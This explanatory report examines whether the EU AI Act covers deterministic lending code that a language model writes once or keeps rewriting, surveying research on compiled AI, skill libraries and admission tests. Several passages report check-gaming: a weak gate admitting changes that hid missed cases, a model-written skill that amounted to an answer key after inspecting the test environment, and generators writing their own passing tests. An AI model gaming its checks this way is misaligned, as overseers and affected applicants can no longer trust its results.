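# Deployed code that a language model keeps rewriting, and whether AI law covers it

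## The question and a running example

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes new text on request, including computer code. A company can set one up to keep rewriting a piece of software after release, on a schedule or whenever the software's results get worse. The resulting software may consist of fixed rules that always return the same answer to the same input, with no model running while they decide a case. It is unclear whether laws on artificial intelligence cover this kind of software. The question matters in the European Union because its main AI law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), places duties on the makers and users of "AI systems" and on the makers of general-purpose AI models, but doesn't regulate other software.

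### A lender with a 200-line program

The running example is a lender that makes consumer loans. A program of about 200 lines decides every application. It reads a few facts about the applicant (income, existing debts, missed payments, time in the current job) and applies a chain of if-then rules. For example, it refuses applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of net income or who missed two payments in the past year. Applicants who pass every rule get the loan. Identical applications get identical answers, and an auditor could read the whole program in an hour.

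Now suppose that a language model wrote those 200 lines. The lender could have arranged this in at least four ways.

In version A, called one-off generation, the model wrote the program once. The lender's staff tested and installed it, and it has run unchanged since. It will change only when people decide to change it.

Version B is reviewed regeneration. Every month, the model receives the running program and the latest repayment data, and proposes a revised program. One month it might propose lowering the 40% limit to 36% and adding a rule about applicants who have just changed jobs. A credit officer reads each proposal, and nothing goes live without the officer's approval.

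Version C, called automatic regeneration, uses the same model, data and monthly schedule but has no officer. A new program replaces the old one as soon as it passes an automated check called an admission test. The test might run past applications through the new rules and compare the answers with what borrowers repaid.

Version D uses per-request generation: when an application arrives, the model writes a new program for that applicant alone. The program runs and decides, and the lender files it away. This is the only version in which a model runs at the time of the decision, though the answer still comes from the code and not directly from the model.

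In this report, the generator is the language model together with its prompts and tools, including the lender's instructions to the model and any access the model has to the repayment database. The generated program is the deterministic code the generator produces, which decides applications without calling a model. Regeneration means replacing all or part of a deployed program with a new version from the generator.

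On any given day, the programs in A, B and C could be identical. They differ in how the code was produced and how it changes later. An applicant whose debt payments take 38% of income would get a loan under version A in both March and April. Under B or C, the same applicant might get the loan in March and be refused in April, with nothing changed except the code. Is the lender's software an AI system in all four versions, in some of them or in none? If the answer differs between them, which feature makes the difference: the machine authorship, the repeated rewriting, the absence of an officer, or the presence of a model at the moment of decision? The example leaves open whether the staff gave the model a finished lending policy to turn into code or a file of old loans in which to find the rules.

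Versions B and C closely resemble a credit pipeline described in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026). The pipeline is made up of language-model agents and may edit its own instruction texts, tool calls and checks, while the underlying models stay fixed. Every edit must pass one gate, which writes a record before the edit goes live. Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation, using synthetic alerts from a compliance screen that flags risky customers. In the scenario, the rules had been reinterpreted and the old screen was flagging too many people. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases that the gate had not seen.

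Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a weaker check, which admitted any change that produced fewer visible errors in the latest batch of cases. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so a screen that stopped flagging people looked like an improvement. The weaker check admitted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs the final screen missed more than 10% of the cases it should have caught. A random search, not a language model, proposed the changes in these tests, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a model would write loan rules. They are still relevant to version C, where only the admission test can stop a bad rewrite from being used on the next applicant. Akhtyamov lets whoever deploys the system decide whether a human must approve changes before release, so the same system could run as version B or version C.

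### What the AI Act covers

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) begin with the point that the Act's rules on systems apply only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The central element of that definition, in Article 3(1), is that an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The guidelines contain no example of a program that a language model wrote. They are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also holds that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that each system should be assessed on its own architecture and functions, so the lender has no list in which to look up its program.

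Meeting the definition often changes very little. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 6 identifies high-risk systems, which carry the heaviest duties. Article 50 adds transparency duties for a limited group of systems, including those that generate synthetic images or text. Article 4 applies to the makers and professional users of any AI system, who must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty is light, and since this summer's amendments it expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Still, it means the European Commission slightly overstates the matter when it says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

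William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, a note on the Commission's draft classification guidelines of 19 May 2026, summarises the two ways a system can become high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are themselves regulated products, or safety components of such products. Article 6(2) covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, which include lending. Point 5(b) of that annex, reproduced in McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, covers AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection.

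In the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system is in scope if it scores a person on payment behaviour and income to support a decision on a consumer loan or a mortgage. Systems that monitor loans already granted, help applicants understand the form, or only value collateral are out of scope. Under the neighbouring heading of public benefits, the Commission also exempts some tools that do a narrow procedural job, such as translating an application for a case handler who then decides. The lender's program does none of these excluded jobs, since it assesses individuals and decides whether they get the loan.

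Its use therefore falls within point 5(b) of Annex III in all four versions. But Annex III covers only AI systems, so a program that does the same job without meeting the definition in Article 3(1) falls outside it. This lender faces either the Act's strictest rules for lawful systems or no duties under the Act, depending on whether its program meets that definition.

### Providers, deployers and the conformity assessment

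The Act divides the duties between two main roles, provider and deployer. Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces both definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, unless the use is private and non-professional.

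When a bank buys finished scoring software from a vendor, the vendor is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer. The lender in the example had its program made for its own use, with a language model it rents from another company, and runs the program under its own name. If the program is an AI system, the lender is both provider and deployer and has the duties of both. The company that supplies the model may have separate duties under Chapter V of the Act, which regulates general-purpose AI models, but those duties do not determine whether the lender's program is an AI system.

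Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the lender would assess its own program and paperwork. Article 43(2), in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, without the outside assessors that the Act calls notified bodies. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* lists the formal steps that go with the assessment: an EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking that also appears on toys and appliances, and registration. An in-house assessment costs less than an external audit, but the lender must also first decide on its own whether its program is an AI system, because no outside body looks at the program before it goes live.

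### The dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The new Article 113 sets 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same two dates for both providers and deployers. The legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that were to supervise the rules.

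So in October 2026 the lender has no high-risk duties yet, however its program is classified. It has a little under fourteen months to work out whether it will have any.

Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), as the European Parliament and Council reworded it, the Act applies to a high-risk system that went into service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Suppose that the lender installs version A in 2026 and never changes it. Even if version A is an AI system, the high-risk duties would not apply to it. Versions B and C could start on the same day with the same code, but their status would depend on whether one of the monthly rewrites after 2 December 2027 significantly changed their design.

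### What turns on the answer for the lender

If the program is an AI system and the duties apply, the lender, as provider, needs a continuous process for managing risk, rules for data quality, technical documentation and automatic logs. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* matches these four requirements to Articles 9 to 12. The lender also needs a quality management system.

As deployer, it has a second set of duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the job, monitor the system in operation, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in decisions about them. Financial institutions that comply with the governance rules of financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty, and they can keep the logs with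 the records that law already requires. Deployers that score credit must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and update the assessment when things change, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes.

Applicants also gain the right to ask for an explanation of an individual decision and to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Most breaches by providers and deployers carry fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

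Most of these duties would be about equally demanding for versions A, B and C, but control of changes would not. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. In version A, this issue arises only when people decide to alter the program. In B and C it arises every month, and in D there is new code for every applicant.

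If the program is not an AI system, however, none of this applies, and neither does the light AI literacy duty. The lender could then replace its rules every night without breaching the AI Act, even with no technical file and no notice to applicants.

Other law would still bind it. Rules against discrimination, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) all bear on credit decisions, whether or not the software counts as an "AI system". A leading GDPR case on credit scores concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* describes how SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that person's behaviour from the group's. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if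 a lender draws strongly on it. The test depends on automation and the weight of the score in the lender's decision, not on whether a programmer or a language model wrote the scoring code.

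## How models write and rewrite deployed code

The lender's four versions differ in who approves a change. Such systems also vary in what triggers a rewrite, what the generator reads, what runs when an application comes in, and how the lender restores an earlier version.

### Five variables

A rewrite can start when someone asks for it, when a month has passed, when the program's results get worse, when the incoming data changes or, in version D, when a new application arrives.

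The generator may read a written specification, such as a lending policy that says to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of net income. A person has then already chosen the rule, and the generator does little more than translate it into code. The generator may instead read operating data, such as last year's loans and repayments, and arrive at the 40% limit itself. Many generators read both. The resulting line of code can be identical either way, so an auditor who has only the program can't tell where the number came from.

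Admission is the step between a draft and a running program. A draft can be admitted by a person, by an automated test, or by a person who sees only the drafts that passed a test.

When an application comes in, versions A to C run only the generated program. But in some published systems, the fixed code calls a language model for part of the job, such as reading a scanned document.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version after a bad one has gone live. The lender can do this only if it kept the earlier version. Restoring March's program in May stops the wrong refusals but doesn't undo those made in April, which the lender can correct only if it also recorded which version decided each application.

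| | What triggers a rewrite | What the generator reads | Who or what admits a version | What runs at the decision | How the lender rolls back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off generation (A) | People decide to commission a change | Usually a specification, sometimes past data | Automated checks, staff or both, once | The fixed program | Staff reinstall an older program, if one exists |
| Reviewed regeneration (B) | A schedule, a new policy or a case the program got wrong | The running program, with new policy text or operating data | A person, usually after automated checks | The latest approved program | Staff reinstate the previous approved version |
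| Automatic regeneration (C) | A schedule or a fall in measured performance | The running program, operating data and test results | The admission test | The latest program that passed | Staff or monitoring software restore a stored version |
| Per-request generation (D) | Each new application | The application and the lender's instructions | Automated checks, if any | The model, then the program it has just written | No standing version exists; staff change the instructions or the model and reopen past cases |

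### One-off generation as compilation

A compiler turns source code into a program a machine can run, and it plays no part when the program runs. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose using language models the same way for office workflows, mainly in healthcare.

In their pipeline, a person first specifies the workflow in a structured text file. A component called the orchestrator then picks a template from a library of tested code skeletons, such as one for processing records in batches. It adds ready-made modules for jobs such as database access, and text setting out legal constraints such as the American rules on health data. All of this goes to the model in a single prompt. The model writes only the business logic, typically 20 to 50 lines, to fill the gap in the template. For the lender, the template would fetch the applicant's record and log the result, and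 the model would write the if-then rules in between.

The assembled program must then pass four checks in order. A security check scans the code for known weaknesses, such as openings that let an outsider send commands to the database. A syntax check confirms that the code is well formed. An execution check runs the program on test inputs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. An accuracy check compares its outputs with known correct answers. If the program fails a check, the system sends the errors back to the model to generate new code. This loop runs only before release, so a program that passes does not change once it is deployed.

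The published algorithm has no step where a person approves the code. People write the specification, and a program is then accepted if it passes the checks. One-off generation therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code, although the lender's staff could add an approval step.

Trooskens and colleagues tested the pipeline on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. In each task, a system must choose the right software function for a request in ordinary language and fill in the function's parameters. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code. The pipeline completed 384 tasks, or 96%. In the other 16, the generated code gave wrong outputs, and the accuracy check caught all of them before release. They conclude that whatever gets through the pipeline is fully reliable. That conclusion rests partly on a simulated comparison and on tasks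 with one clear right answer. Lending decisions have no known right answer when they are made, because the lender learns only years later who repaid.

Providers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens once, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens per request. The two methods use the same number of tokens after about 17 transactions (9,600 divided by 552). After 1,000 transactions, the direct method has used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as the program. The compiled program was also faster, with a median of 4.5 milliseconds compared with two seconds. It always returned the same output for the same input, while the model queried directly did so 95% of the time.

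These figures assume that the code stays the same for all 1,000 transactions, but they also show that rewriting it is cheap. If they carried over to lending, a lender that regenerated its program every month would recover the cost of the tokens with the month's eighteenth application. Token costs therefore give the lender little reason to prefer version A to version B or C.

#### When the fixed program still calls a model

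Fixed rules work poorly on some inputs. Trooskens and colleagues also ran tests on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and many different layouts. A program that relied only on text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A variant called Code Factory keeps the sequence of steps in fixed code but calls a model to extract each field, with the prompt and answer format set in advance. It extracted 80.0% correctly, the same as asking the model directly. On the individual lines of the invoices, it scored 80.4%, compared with 74.5% for the model alone.

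Their worked example is a health insurer that must approve a drug before a patient can have it. A model reads the patient's chart and returns four facts, including whether the patient has type 2 diabetes and what their body mass index is. If the blood sugar value is implausible, the case goes to a person. Otherwise, fixed rules decide. They approve patients who either have the diagnosis or have a body mass index of at least 30 and have had earlier treatment fail. The model never decides on coverage, but if it misreads the chart, the rules can refuse someone who qualifies. A lender could build a similar system by having a model read payslips and pass the income figure to the 200-line program. The program's rules would still be deterministic, but a model would run for every applicant.

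#### What happens when the world changes

Trooskens and colleagues define compiled AI partly by the model running once, but they also call it an "evolutionary system". When accuracy drops, operators can find the code responsible and trigger what the paper calls targeted regeneration. They list continuous regeneration cycles as future work and warn that changing the model may require new validation. They give no separate procedure for a changed specification, but the obvious course is to edit it and rerun the whole pipeline.

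The program is still version A if the lender's staff start that run after a change of policy. Having a monitoring script start it whenever accuracy falls below a threshold makes the program version C, even though the pipeline and its four checks stay the same and the software needs almost no modification.

Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, describe a related design in which fewer events cause the model to write code. The model receives only a description of the data: column names, types, ranges and some sample values. In their example, a user uploads 10,000 reports of birds and other animals striking aircraft and asks which five species caused the most expensive damage. The model gets the question and a four-kilobyte description of the table, and returns a short program. The program runs on the user's machine and finds that Canada geese caused the most, at $15.4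 million. The user keeps the program and applies it to next year's file without calling the model again.

The stored program lists the columns it needs. If someone renames one of them, a check fails before the program can produce a wrong answer, and a short session with the model repairs the code. The check doesn't catch subtler changes, such as Pawlak and colleagues' example of a file that starts to report costs in thousands of dollars. For the lender, the equivalent would be an income column that switches from monthly to annual figures. Every applicant's debt ratio would fall to a twelfth of its true value, and the 40% rule would refuse almost no one. Because the column names would stay the same, nothing would trigger a rewrite.

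### Reviewed regeneration

In reviewed regeneration, the model only produces drafts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways of combining language models with executable rules, and one of them, "Model as Author", closely matches version B. A new policy text, or a case that the current rules got wrong, triggers a request for the model to draft a rule, a decision table or a test. Software checks the draft, and a person decides whether to adopt it.

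Besides confirming that the code runs, the check applies the rules to stored cases with and without the draft, and reports which cases newly pass, which newly fail and whether any conclusions change. If the model proposes lowering the lender's limit from 40% to 36%, the report could show the credit officer which past borrowers the new limit would have refused and how many of them had repaid in full. Without it, the officer would see only the changed number and would have to guess its effect.

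Handschuh and colleagues also require the system to store every model answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs. An auditor can then trace where a rule came from, which would not be possible from the code alone. They found the pattern in applications of FrameX, their own rule engine, but say it would work with other engines.

The same catalogue includes the reverse pattern, in which a model reviews a change to the rules before release and a human reviewer decides what to do about its comments. A lender could use both patterns, with one model drafting changes and another reviewing them.

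### Automatic regeneration and skill libraries

Without the officer, the admission test is the only check, as it was in Akhtyamov's simulated compliance screen. Researchers have studied this arrangement most closely in AI agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Many agents keep a library of skills. A skill is a reusable procedure stored outside the model, usually as a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent can add to the library and edit it, so the agent's behaviour can change while the model stays the same.

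The idea goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that Voyager set itself increasingly complex tasks, and when it succeeded at a new one, its solution became a candidate for its skill library. The skills were programs that Voyager could call in later tasks. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat Voyager as the standard example of building skills from successful runs.

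The field has grown quickly since then. Of the 124 papers Li (2026) reviewed in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, 103 date from 2026 and two from 2023. Li divides the life of a skill into eight stages, including a check before the skill enters the library and, at the end, records of its origin and the ability to roll it back. Simplified, the cycle has six steps: create, test, store, retrieve, revise and retire.

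#### The cycle in MUSE-Autoskill

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at ByteDance that goes through the whole cycle. When no stored skill fits the task, the agent specifies the purpose, inputs and expected outputs of the skill it needs. The system then writes the instruction file and, where useful, scripts and tests for them.

If the new skill has tests, it must pass them in a sandbox before the system registers it. Skills without tests face weaker checks, such as whether they execute at all and how the run that produced them turned out. When a check fails, the agent reads the error message, patches the skill and tries again.

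Registered skills go into a catalogue, which the agent receives at the start of every task. The agent picks a skill by its short description, then reads the full instructions. Each skill has a notes file where the agent records lessons from use, such as an input format that caused trouble. If a skill fails, the agent revises or regenerates it. The system can merge overlapping skills and drop those that are unused or keep failing.

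No person approves anything in this cycle. The generator writes the tests that its code must pass. If it gets the task wrong, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake, and the skill will pass. Lin and colleagues accept that passing doesn't guarantee correctness. The lender could avoid the problem by having its staff write the admission test, or by using a test set that the generator never sees.

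A skill library also differs from the lender's program in a way that matters for the law, because the agent must run a language model on every task to choose a skill and follow its instructions. Only the scripts inside a skill resemble the lender's program.

#### Do skills written by models help?

Lin and colleagues tested their agent on 75 tasks, five times each. The agent first attempted each task without a skill, turned usable runs into skills, and then attempted the same tasks again. It scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with its own skills and 59.67% with skills written by people. It produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. The published averages imply that it had scored zero on the other 28 from the start, so all of the gain from its own skills came from tasks it could already solve at least some of the time. This is good evidence that storing a working procedure makes an agent more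 consistent on the same task, but much weaker evidence that the procedure will work on a new one. Version C would depend on its procedures working on new cases, because its rules come from past borrowers and apply to new applicants.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested seven combinations of models and agent software on 84 tasks with automatic pass-or-fail checks. Skills that people had selected and reviewed raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average. For five of the combinations, the researchers also removed those skills and told the model to write the relevant procedures itself before starting. The pass rate was then 1.3 points lower on average than with no skills at all. One combination improved, by 1.4 points, and the worst fell by 5.6. Some of the procedures were too vague to help, such as those that named a data-processing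 library without instructions for using it. In specialised fields such as manufacturing and finance, the models often failed to recognise that they needed specialist knowledge.

In a revised version of the benchmark, Li and colleagues used newer models and had one session write the skill and another use it. Self-written skills now lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. Part of this loss is unrelated to the skills' quality, because in ten of the twelve runs the researchers examined for two of the combinations, they found no sign that the second session had looked at the skill. In the clearest success, the session that wrote the skill had been able to inspect the test environment, and the skill amounted to an answer key for that one task.

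The timing of the writing probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results. In the first SkillsBench test, the model wrote its procedures before trying the task, while in MUSE-Autoskill the agent wrote them after a run it could learn from. If so, a generator that sees which borrowers repaid should write better rules than one that works from general knowledge alone. But the answer-key case illustrates the risk that a generator that can see the cases in the admission test may write rules that fit those cases and fail on other borrowers.

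#### How often skills change, and why

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, measured how skills change in ordinary use. They collected 84,200 skills from the software platform GitHub, with 750,898 recorded changes. Of these skills, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after their creation, and 4% had more than 20. The study included only skills with more than three recorded versions, which excludes those that people wrote and never changed, so the typical skill on GitHub probably changes even less.

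The next change to a skill followed within a week in 83.1% of cases and took more than a month in only 6%. The paper attributes this to developers making quick adjustments after first use until the skill settles down. Most skills that kept changing came with extra documents, scripts or resources tied to a particular project, and had to be updated as that project changed. The lender's monthly schedule differs because it produces proposals whether or not anything has gone wrong.

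Huang and colleagues had a language model label the reason for each change to 5,628 of the more active skills. Its labels matched those of human annotators 84% of the time. About half of the changes improved something that already worked, for instance by filling in missing detail. The rest were repairs, adaptations to outside changes, and precautions.

Changes meant to improve security often had no measurable effect. The researchers ran two automatic scanners before and after 876 such changes. The number of serious warnings fell in 15.2% of cases with one scanner and 10.8% with the other. In most cases it stayed the same, and in some it rose. This is a reason to test what a rewrite does, whatever its purpose.

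The study is limited evidence about version C for two reasons. It treats the changes as the work of developers, so it can't show how many a model wrote or how many went live without review. Also, only 14.6% of the skills contained scripts, and the rest were mainly written instructions for a model to follow. Most of what changes in these libraries is therefore text, and generated programs like the lender's are less common.

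### Per-request generation

Robotics researchers use the phrase "code as policy" for agents that write a control program for the task at hand. For example, when told to put a block in a bowl, the model writes a few lines of code that call the robot's functions for finding and moving objects, and the robot runs them. Jiang and colleagues use "policy" to mean whatever maps an agent's observations to its next action, and executable code can be one form of policy. Voyager worked similarly, but it kept the programs that succeeded.

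Pawlak and colleagues call the office equivalent a code-interpreter agent. A user asks a question about a file, and the model writes a program, runs it in a sandbox and revises it based on the output until it has an answer. Usually no one keeps the program. Pawlak and colleagues cite a count of one developer's sessions with coding agents over eight months, in which about a quarter of the code, some 350,000 lines, was written once, run once and never saved.

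Version D applies this method to loans, and its weak point is consistency. Pawlak and colleagues note that such an agent may handle the same request differently from one run to the next and give different answers. Two applicants with identical finances could therefore be judged by different rules on the same day. Each program would still be deterministic, so the inconsistency would arise when the model wrote the code.

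Checking the programs is also harder. An officer could read every program before it ran, but would have to review one for each applicant. Automated checks scale better, but if the token counts from *Compiled AI* applied, putting each applicant's program through the full pipeline would use about 17 times as many tokens as asking the model directly whether to grant the loan.

The lender files each program, so an auditor can find the exact rules used to refuse a given person. But the auditor can't read the lender's rules as a whole, because no single set exists. If the lender wanted a single set, it could reuse one filed program for every later applicant, which would turn version D into version A. Pawlak and colleagues recommend this kind of reuse for data analysis because it saves money and gives repeatable answers.

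## Whether code written once by a model counts as inferring

Version A tests whether machine authorship alone is enough to bring a program under the AI Act, because the program doesn't change after installation. If the Act covers version A, it would cover versions B and C even without their monthly rewriting. If the Act doesn't cover version A, the rewriting might bring the other two under it.

### The one element in doubt

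Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The definition adds that the system has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions that can affect its surroundings. The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements. This summer the European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of a "safety component", also in Article 3, but did not change the definition of an AI system.

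The lender's program clearly has five of the seven elements. It runs on a machine, it has an objective (lending to people who will repay), and it produces decisions that affect applicants. It also has enough autonomy, because the Commission accepts any system that can produce an output by itself, even from inputs that a person typed in. Adaptiveness is optional, since the definition says only that a system "may" exhibit it. That leaves inference, which the Commission treats as indispensable.

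The legislators explain inference in recital 12. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Under recital 12, inferring can mean obtaining outputs from inputs, as a spam filter does when it labels an e-mail. It can also mean deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data, as training software does when it produces the filter from thousands of e-mails that people have labelled.

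The recital names two families of techniques that make inference possible. Machine learning uses data to work out how to reach an objective. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches reason from knowledge or a task description that someone has put into symbolic form. The recital also excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

Defining "inferring" as obtaining outputs from inputs can't separate AI from other software, because any program does that, even one that adds two numbers. The status of version A therefore depends on whether the program counts as deriving an algorithm and on who defined its rules.

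### Building and use

The Commission divides a system's life into a building phase, before deployment, and a use phase, after it. It took this division from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Article 3(1) also follows the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word. OECD members approved that definition in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on it the following March.

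OECD's *What is AI?*, an article on the memorandum, explains why the building phase matters. Researchers see a language model's apparent intelligence as arising in training, when the model learns relationships without precise instructions. Users notice it only when they query the finished product. Engineers who build a rule-based system by hand supply part of the intelligence themselves.

The article also reproduces the memorandum's explanation that the words "infer how to generate outputs" *also* refer to the building phase. In paragraph 29 of its guidelines, the Commission makes the same point without the word "also". Taken literally, its version ties the phrase to building alone, so the lender would only have to look at how the program got its rules, not at what it does with an application. The omission may be an accident. In paragraph 28, the Commission more cautiously links deriving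 models and algorithms "primarily" to building.

In *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (2025), a guide for data protection practitioners, Bellon, Capel and colleagues take inference to cover both phases. They conclude that AI systems are essentially software that people develop with techniques such as machine learning, statistics or logic. By that summary, whether software is AI depends largely on how it was developed.

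In version A, building ends before use begins, but that isn't true of every system. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the stages of a system's life, from planning to retirement, and notes that they often repeat and need not happen in order.

### The wide and the narrow reading

The argument for treating version A as an AI system, here called the wide reading, has four steps:

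1. A system can meet the definition through what happened during its building phase.
2. A language model that writes a program derives an algorithm from its inputs, which are its instructions and any data it read.
3. People alone therefore did not define the program's rules, so the exclusion in recital 12 does not apply.
4. The program is therefore an AI system, although no model runs when it decides a case.

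Paragraph 10 of the Commission's guidelines allows an element of the definition to appear in only one phase, before or after release. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* adds that every mandatory element must appear at least once. If that is right, inference before release is enough to satisfy the inference element.

On the narrow reading, the system that the lender puts into service must itself do the inferring. The generator is then only a tool that the lender's developers used, like a text editor or a compiler, and the 200 lines it wrote are ordinary software.

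### Whether the program itself must infer

The grammar of Article 3(1) favours the narrow reading, because the subject of "infers" is the system, which infers from input that "it receives". Recital 12 likewise refers to AI systems' capability to derive algorithms. In version A the generator had that capability, and it is almost certainly an AI system itself. The Commission lists "content", meaning new material such as text, among the outputs of AI systems, and the 200 lines are text that the generator produced. A letter written by a language model isn't an AI system, and a defender of the narrow reading would say the same of a program written by one.

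Unlike a letter, though, code can decide loan applications. A strict version of the narrow reading would also exclude far too much, because most trained models now in use would fall outside the Act if a deployed system had to derive its own model. One of the Commission's own examples of an AI system is a spam filter. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, training software works out which features go with which label, and the finished filter sorts new mail. The training software, not the filter, derives the model, and the provider need not ship that software with the filter.

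A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the filter still infers in use, because it applies what it learned in training to new e-mails, whereas the lender's program only follows rules. That reply assumes a clear difference between applying a learned model and following rules, but decision trees show that there may be none.

### A decision tree exported as rules

To build a decision tree, the lender gives a learning program its file of old loans, including who repaid. The program searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates good borrowers from bad ones. That question might be whether debt payments exceed 37% of net income. The program then splits each group again, perhaps by missed payments, and continues until further questions no longer help. The OECD article describes the result as symbolic rules that software has learned, in the form of a tree of conditions.

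An engineer can export such a tree as a list of if-then statements, delete the learning program and install only the statements. The original tree is a standard product of supervised learning, the technique that produced the spam filter, and the exported version gives every applicant the same answer. The exported tree should therefore have the same legal status as the original. Otherwise providers could easily avoid the Act by changing the file format, because an engineer can write out any trained model, even a large neural network, as a long series of arithmetic instructions.

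But the exported tree could match the version A program line for line if the generator had derived a 37% threshold from the same old loans. In both cases, software set the threshold from data before release, and fixed rules apply it afterwards. Anyone who accepts that the exported tree is an AI system needs a reason to treat version A differently.

One possible reason is that tree-learning software learns from the loan file by a set procedure, while the language model learned earlier from other text and only reads the loan file in its prompt. This distinction is weak, because a generator with ordinary software tools could run a tree-learning program and copy the thresholds into its code, which would clearly be machine learning. Even if it estimated the threshold by reading the file, the rule would still come from data and no person would have chosen it.

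The lender might instead rely on the Commission's exclusions for simple methods, which cover systems that do no better than a basic statistical rule. But the Commission's examples are very basic, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A chain of rules about income, debts, missed payments and job history does more than that.

Another exclusion mentions logistic regression, a statistical method that weights each fact about an applicant to estimate the chance of default. Data Protection Report expected the financial industry to welcome this, since regression is a common way to score consumers. But the Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, naming regression as one such method, and doesn't clearly exclude systems that use regression to score people. If lenders can rely on the exclusion, a scorecard that a statistician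 fitted to 50,000 loans would fall outside the Act, while cruder rules that a language model derived from the same loans might still be covered.

### A compiler and a written policy

The case for calling version A an AI system is much weaker if the staff gave the generator a finished lending policy. A compiler also derives an algorithm from its input, since it produces machine instructions that nobody typed, but nobody would call a payroll program AI just because it was compiled. The source code already determines what the program must do with every input, and the compiler preserves those results. Even a compiler that used a trained model to find the fastest arrangement of instructions would produce the same payslips.

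The wide reading is too broad if deriving an algorithm only means producing code from an input, because compilers do that too. To exclude them, deriving must mean something closer to working out what the rules should be.

A generator that receives a complete policy does nearly the same job as a compiler, which is why Trooskens and colleagues describe their pipeline as compilation. The comparison fails where the policy is incomplete. A policy that sets the 40% limit may not specify whether overtime counts as income, over how many months to average a freelancer's earnings, or what to do when the income field is blank. A compiler would reject such incomplete instructions. A language model will usually pick an answer, which can determine whether a freelancer close to the limit gets the loan.

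Human programmers often fill the same gaps, but they are natural persons and the generator isn't. If a court took the word "solely" in recital 12 literally, the exclusion would not apply if the generator had filled even one gap. A court could instead ask who settled the rules that decide most cases, and disregard the rest. That seems more sensible, because otherwise how the program treats a blank field could determine whether the Act applies. The lender can reduce the risk by covering such cases in its policy and testing the program on them.

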